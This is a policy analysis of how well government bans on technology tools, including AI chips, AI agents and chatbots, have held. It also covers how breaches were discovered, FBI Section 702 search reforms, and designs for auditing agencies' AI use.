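China has restricted foreign technology in state bodies for security reasons and to help its own chipmakers. In November 2025 Reuters reported that new data centres with any state funding could use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel their orders, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). LexisNexis' *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* adds that regulators would decide case by case on projects further along. The rule is therefore strictest for projects that have built little around foreign chips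 and so have the lowest switching costs. The American company Nvidia makes better AI chips than its Chinese rivals, so builders have a reason to look for exceptions.

In March 2026, Chinese authorities acted against OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks on its user's computer, after its use surged across the country (Tom's Hardware, *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*). They warned agencies and state-owned companies not to install it on office devices, and some staff had to report existing copies for checks and possible removal (Bloomberg Law, *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies*, 2026). Some employers extended the ban to personal phones on their networks (The Star, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*, 2026).

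Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify the one about OpenClaw. Neither shows whether anyone obeyed. In a country where auditors and reporters have less freedom to publish embarrassing findings, a lack of known breaches is even weaker evidence of compliance than it is in the United States.

### The cases side by side

The entries below are judgements, and several rely on statements by officials who had a stake in the matter. "Secrecy" means how hard it was for outsiders to tell whether anyone was using the tool.

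| Case | Capability gap | Permitted substitute | Switching cost | Who enforced the rule | Secrecy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | Little or none | Rival antivirus software | Low, but high for embedded code | DHS | Low | Held, with remnants |
| Interior's drones | Large | Approved drones, few and costly | High | The department's leaders | Low | Held, with emergency exceptions |
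| Claude at the Pentagon | Apparently small by autumn | ChatGPT and Grok | High | The defense secretary | Medium | Held, though late |
| TikTok | None for most staff, large for publicity | Other social media | Low | Each agency, under the budget office | Low for accounts, high for devices | Mostly held until the White House wanted the app |
| GCC High | Unproven | Amazon's and Google's clouds | Very high by 2024 | FedRAMP | Medium | Approval after the fact |
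| ICE's face-scanning app | Not measured | Separate database searches | Low at first | ICE, under the budget office | Medium | Used before the safeguards were complete |
| Signal at the Defense Department | Small for Hegseth, larger in Romania | Official systems, lacking in Romania | Low | Commanders, with later audits | High | Broken |
| Facial recognition in New Orleans | Probably large | A slow state centre | Low | The police, reporting to the council | High | Circumvented through a private network |
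| Landmark | Unknown | Other phone-tracking services | Unknown | The FBI | High | Used by a contractor, FBI's knowledge disputed |
| Mythos at the NSA | Probably large | Unknown | None at first | The Pentagon | High | Reportedly used, perhaps lawfully |
| Public chatbots | Often large | Often none | Low | Managers and network blocks | High | Widely used, breaches uncounted |
| Total Information Awareness | Unknown | Existing methods | Unknown | Congress | High | Office closed, parts continued |
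| Chinese data centres | Probably large | Chinese chips | Low for new projects | Regulators | High | Unknown |

The capability gap between a banned tool and its alternatives correctly predicts whether the ban held in many of these cases. Agencies gave up Kaspersky and Claude, which had close rivals, while New Orleans police, the NSA and many ordinary staff used restricted tools that probably had no close rival available to them. Interior is the clearest exception, because it kept to its ban without a close substitute. The General Services Administration is the opposite exception, because its staff broke the rule for a slightly more convenient conference camera when compliant ones were on sale.

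Leaders' commitment to a ban fits the outcomes at least as well. DHS wanted Kaspersky removed, Hegseth wanted Claude removed, and Interior's leaders had grounded the drones themselves. By contrast, Hegseth used Signal himself, the Justice Department's technology chief defended GCC High, and the White House opened the TikTok account. Interior's leaders could also tell whether staff were obeying, because a drone is hard to buy or fly without leaving a record, while a detective's text message to a private camera network is much easier to miss.

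Interior's exceptions probably helped as well. They covered fires and rescues, where a ban might have led to deaths and staff would have had the strongest reason to break it. The ban still applied mostly to work that can wait, such as surveying wildlife. In terms of the model based on Becker's work, the department had made waivers easy to get where staff needed them most, and a breach elsewhere was likely to be discovered.

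How hard a technology is to replace doesn't consistently predict whether a ban on it holds. GCC High and Claude were both deeply embedded, but the government removed only Claude. Most of the failures involved secrecy, but secrecy may be a result of breaking a rule as much as a cause, since people who break rules have a reason to hide it.

### Why the table can't give a rate or prove a cause

Three of the thirteen bans in the table clearly held, but the share of all bans that hold could be very different. Kaspersky and the drones are in the table because agencies obeyed, while most of the others are there because reporters or auditors found something wrong. Suppose a government has 1,000 restrictions and its agencies break 50 of them, or 5%. If reporters write about 10 of the broken restrictions and 5 of the obeyed ones, agencies will have broken two-thirds of the restrictions in the published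 cases.

The causes are just as hard to separate. The table has five possible explanations for each outcome. Even if each had only two values, there would be 32 combinations, too many for thirteen cases to cover. The explanations also tend to occur together. Powerful surveillance tools are usually secret, and secret tools usually have weak outside enforcement, so the table can't show whether power, secrecy or weak enforcement led to a breach.

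Hindsight also affects the entries. The gap between Claude and its rivals looks small partly because the Pentagon managed without Claude and because the official who removed it praised the replacements. If the Pentagon had kept Claude, the February evidence that other companies were "just behind" might have been read as a sign that no rival was good enough. A fair test would measure the gap before anyone knew whether the agency would comply.

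The TikTok ban could have supported a better study. It applied the same rule to every executive agency at the same time, and Young required agencies to report within 120 days how many exceptions they had approved in each category. Those numbers would show how often agencies asked to depart from the rule and for what kind of work, but not how often they broke it. Auditors could have estimated the rate of breaches by checking a random sample of phones at every agency, though only for an app that most officials could do without.

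## How breaches were discovered, and which checks changed behaviour

Overseers can go looking for breaches or wait for somebody to complain. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) called the first approach police patrols and the second fire alarms. In a police patrol, legislators or their auditors check a sample of an agency's work whether or not anyone has objected. With fire alarms, they give citizens and interest groups the means to learn what the agency is doing and object, and step in only when someone does. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly prefers fire alarms, because patrols waste time on agencies that have done nothing wrong.

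Oversight that relies on complaints works only if the people affected know what an agency has done. Doctors who lose fees under a new payment rule notice at once, but people whose faces the police have searched for usually never find out. A legislator also has to respond, and Hall and Miler (2008) noted that scholars knew far less about why individual legislators intervene than about the procedures that let them. All members of Congress benefit when someone oversees an agency, but each has a reason to leave the work to the others. Feinstein is more optimistic, arguing in *Congress in the Administrative State* that oversight significantly affects agencies even though Congress is poorly designed for it. Lupia and McCubbins (1994) pointed out in *Learning from Oversight* that pessimists simply assume expert officials will mislead legislators, while optimists assume oversight is enough to prevent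 it.

### Who found the breaches

The table sorts 22 breaches and suspected breaches by who first established publicly what had happened.

| Who established it | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters using leaks, sources or luck | Landmark, Hegseth's Signal chat, Microsoft's engineers in China, BriefCam in France, DeepSeek at the Pentagon, ChatGPT at CISA, Mythos at the NSA, the surviving parts of Total Information Awareness | 8 |
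| Reporters or researchers requesting records | Facial recognition in Austin and New Orleans, licence-plate data in Washington State | 3 |
| Government auditors | Signal at the Defense Digital Service, unapproved apps in Romania, GSA's cameras, phone location data, tax investigators' access to TikTok | 5 |
| Regulators | Clearview in Canada and Sweden, the European Commission's Microsoft contract, the child protection worker in Victoria | 4 |
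| The agency's own published report | Facial recognition in San Francisco, ICE's face-scanning app | 2 |
| Litigation | None | 0 |

People with no official power over the agency involved established half of the cases. No case first came to light through a lawsuit, but lawsuits produced some of the best evidence about motives, such as the FBI's files on Pegasus and the four-page memo behind the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic.

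Sorting breaches by how they were discovered takes some judgement. France's regulator, for instance, confirmed part of what reporters had published a year earlier. The tally also can't show which method catches the largest share of breaches, because nobody can count the undiscovered ones.

Even auditors often discovered breaches only because someone had complained. GSA's inspector general looked into the cameras after an employee raised concerns, and the Pentagon's investigators found that the Defense Digital Service was using Signal while they were following up hotline complaints about something else.

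Publicity usually ended the practice it exposed. The FBI's director cancelled the Landmark contract, and Microsoft took its engineers in China off Pentagon work within days. The effect was weaker in New Orleans, where police paused the automatic alerts but officers kept sending photographs to the private camera network. Auditors' recommendations had less effect than publicity. GSA bought more cameras during the audit of its first purchase. The European regulator's binding order led to a better contract for the Commission, though this took more than a year.

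None of these cases comes with a count of breaches before and after the check. The FBI's searches of foreign intelligence data do.

### FBI searches under Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, lets the US government collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. The government obtains these messages from American communications companies, and so also collects messages from Americans who write to those foreigners. FBI staff may search the bureau's share of this data for an American's name or phone number only if they have specific facts suggesting the search will find foreign intelligence. The FBI's breaches therefore involved misusing a permitted tool rather than using a banned product.

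*A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, reports that department lawyers outside the FBI found growing numbers of improper searches from about 2016. In 2018 the court that supervises the programme held that the FBI's practices violated the statute and the Constitution. The FBI responded with more training and a menu of justifications for staff to choose from, but the breaches continued. In one, staff searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

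Many users didn't know they were searching this data, because FBI systems included it in every search unless the user opted out. Between June and August 2021, the FBI changed the default so that users had to opt in. It also began requiring a lawyer's approval to look up 100 or more names in a batch search, which looks up many names with one command.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) publishes the yearly counts. The latest are in ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026).

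| Twelve months to the end of November | FBI search terms about Americans | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | None |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Opt-in default and approval of large batches, from the summer |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Written justifications (from autumn 2021), then, from March, approval by the deputy director and a senior lawyer for searches about politicians and journalists, and by an FBI lawyer for those about religious groups |
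| 2023 | 57,094 | Lawyers approve every batch, from September |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Lawyers approve every search for an American and the Justice Department audits every one, from April |
| 2025 | 7,413 | None |

The 96% fall between 2021 and 2022 exaggerates the effect of the changes, because one investigation into foreign hackers accounted for most of the rise in 2021. Measured from 2020, the fall was 86%. An official fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, gives a 94% drop from 2022 to 2025, but this leaves out the effect of the new default, which was introduced the year before that period starts. The counts also include some foreigners, because the FBI counts every name in a batch if any of them belongs to an American.

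The error rate fell along with the number of searches. Among the searches that Justice Department lawyers reviewed, the share that failed the legal standard fell from 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022. Even so, the Center for Democracy & Technology estimated in *Internal Procedures Will Not Fix FISA 702* (2023) that FBI staff made over 8,000 improper searches in 2022, more than 20 a day. In the year from April 2024, the lawyers checked 9,089 searches for Americans and found that 68 failed the standard. Of those, 37 were typing errors, and in 18 the user lacked enough facts to justify the search.

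Several reforms took effect within months of each other, so the inspector general did not try to measure each one's effect. The evidence is strongest for the new default. Searches went into a "precipitous decline" in the three months after the default changed, and the supervising court could see no other explanation. Requiring approval for every batch of searches probably helped too. Bad batches had produced tens of thousands of improper searches from 2019 to 2021, but reviewers found only two bad batches after the requirement began.

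If many breaches stopped when a default setting changed, the people committing them can't have badly wanted the data. That gives little support to capability pressure as an explanation.

The counts are also incomplete. The FBI's main search system had a filter that let users pick a person from a list of those in contact with a target and read that person's messages. The Justice Department's lawyers learned of the filter in August 2024 and later concluded that each use was a search under the rules. But the system hadn't required approval for those searches or recorded them, so nobody knows how many there were or how many of them involved Americans. The lawyers thought most would have met the legal standard. The lawyers have no access to the system and have discovered such problems by watching FBI staff use it. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and restored it after changing the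 system to log each use.

Several officials told the inspector general that the restrictions might also be deterring staff from running searches that could reveal a threat. They mentioned paperwork, "audit fatigue" and fear of what some staff called "FISA jail", meaning the penalties for improper searches. The concern is reasonable, but nobody had studied it, and no one the inspector general interviewed admitted to being reluctant to search themselves.

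### Six designs for AI restrictions

**A legislative ban on funding** lets auditors check whether an agency is obeying without understanding how the AI works, because payments leave records. But in the best-known example, parts of Total Information Awareness outlived the office that Congress closed. A funding ban also does little about tools that cost the agency nothing, such as Clearview's free trials. The main objection is that agencies can hide banned work in a secret budget. Congress could respond by banning a function, such as searching Americans' records for suspicious patterns, instead of a named programme. That would not have helped in 2003 if legislators themselves had allowed some of the projects to continue.

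The evidence is strongest for mandatory logs with outside audits, because of Section 702. A log lets auditors see what staff did, and having to write down a reason makes staff think before they search. The usual objection is the amount of work that review takes. Lawyers could check 9,089 searches, but nobody could read everything that 1.7 million users type into the Pentagon's AI platform.

Auditors wouldn't have to check every search. In another review, the Justice Department's lawyers took a random sample of 498 FBI searches that staff had labelled as not about Americans, and found four breaches. If every such search had the same chance of selection, the 95% confidence interval for the breach rate is about 0.2% to 2%. The filter whose use wasn't logged is a more serious problem. An AI agent may run dozens of searches to answer one question, and a log that records only the question would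 miss them. Auditors therefore need to be able to test the system themselves.

A published waiver with an end date records who departed from the rule and why, and sets a date when someone must decide again. There is little evidence that publication restrains anyone. US agencies disclosed their 2024 extensions and kept using the systems. End dates do make some breaches easy to spot. FBI approvals lapse after 180 days, and reviewers caught two searches that staff had run under expired approvals.

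To avoid revealing to adversaries which tools they use, agencies could publish only the number of waivers, the rules waived and the end dates, and show the rest to auditors and legislators with security clearance. ODNI already publishes how many emergency batch searches the FBI ran without approval, but not whom they concerned. A good register would also include refusals. The FBI keeps no record of the sensitive searches its deputy director declines to approve, and it rejected the inspector general's advice to start one, so outsiders can't judge how strict the approval is.

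Rules that cover contractors and partner agencies can stop an agency from getting around a restriction through a third party, which Pittsburgh's ban on facial recognition left possible. Austin tried to prevent this, but its detectives still received results from a suburban force. Software settings seem to work better than written rules, judging by the three Washington State agencies that apparently shared their plate-reader data only within the state.

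Police who say they can't inspect every partner's tools, especially during a kidnapping, could instead require partners to name the tool behind each result in one line on a form. If the FBI had required this, Riva would have had to disclose Landmark or lie in writing. For emergencies, the rule can let a named official approve a request quickly, as Austin's city manager could.

If agencies couldn't deploy a product until its review ended, reviewers could reject a flawed one without disrupting existing users. GCC High is the best evidence for this rule, because reviewers who distrusted the product approved it mainly to avoid disrupting agencies that already relied on it. The same review is also evidence against the rule, because it took almost five years and an agency with an urgent need can't wait that long.

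An emergency exception would help if agencies didn't abuse it. The FBI's experience is encouraging. Between March 2022 and May 2025, its staff ran three emergency batch searches without prior approval, compared with 243 approved ones, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. But approval of the most sensitive searches could take weeks or months, so reviewers should have a deadline. If the supplier hasn't produced the necessary evidence by then, they should refuse approval, so that suppliers can't get approval by stalling.

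Funding a permitted substitute before a ban takes effect reduces the capability an agency loses. The Pentagon removed Claude within about seven months, once it had versions of ChatGPT and Grok to use instead. By contrast, Congress banned Kaspersky's embedded code without paying for new equipment.

The drawback of providing a substitute is cost, because the government may have to upgrade it every time the restricted tool improves. An agency can limit the cost by testing both tools on the same tasks and paying for a substitute only where the difference matters. The Interior Department grounded its other drones before estimating how far the approved ones fell short, but a test beforehand would have been more useful. Sometimes no substitute exists, which may have been the case when the NSA wanted Mythos.

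### Where classified AI use leaves overseers blind

Outsiders can't tell which AI models the intelligence agencies use, because the public inventories don't have to cover national security systems. They can't count the exceptions either, because agencies report those to the White House, not the public. The supplier may know little more, since Anthropic could not see the prompts that the Pentagon sent to Claude. If a classified model wrongly flags someone as a threat, that person may never find out, and so can't report the mistake.

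Inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees can see more than the public can, but they depend on agencies to keep good records and maintain good controls. The NSA's inspector general found that the agency had not finished building a system to prevent improper searches for Americans, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Declassified Report Reveals NSA Broke Surveillance Rules*. The Intelligence Oversight Board, which monitors whether intelligence agencies obey the law, has no power to punish them, according to its parent body, the President's Intelligence Advisory Board.

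Section 702 shows that secret work can still have a strong check. Agencies must report every breach they identify to the supervising court, which can refuse permission to collect data. In February 2025 the court rejected a plan to collect intelligence on drug trafficking because the NSA's and CIA's procedures did not spell out a stricter standard for information about Americans. The government amended the procedures, and the court approved the plan seven weeks later. Agencies do not need similar permission from a court before using a classified AI model.

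That system depends on the court having full information and on the public seeing its rulings. The FBI and the Justice Department's lawyers often disagreed about basic definitions, and poor communication between them delayed reports to the court about breaches, according to EPIC's *DOJ Report Highlights Disagreements Between FBI, DOJ on Key FISA Processes* (2022). The programme's statutory authority expired on 12 June 2026 (McKinney, *Victory! 702 has Expired!*, 2026), and the programme now runs on a court order from that March.

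The government has not released the opinion behind the order, which EPIC says describes "major compliance problems". EPIC sued for the opinion in November. In *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, Laperruque (2026) accuses the administration of breaking the law to conceal its own misconduct. Until the opinion is public, outsiders can't tell whether the problems involve the FBI's searches, or whether the FBI's low error rate has lasted.
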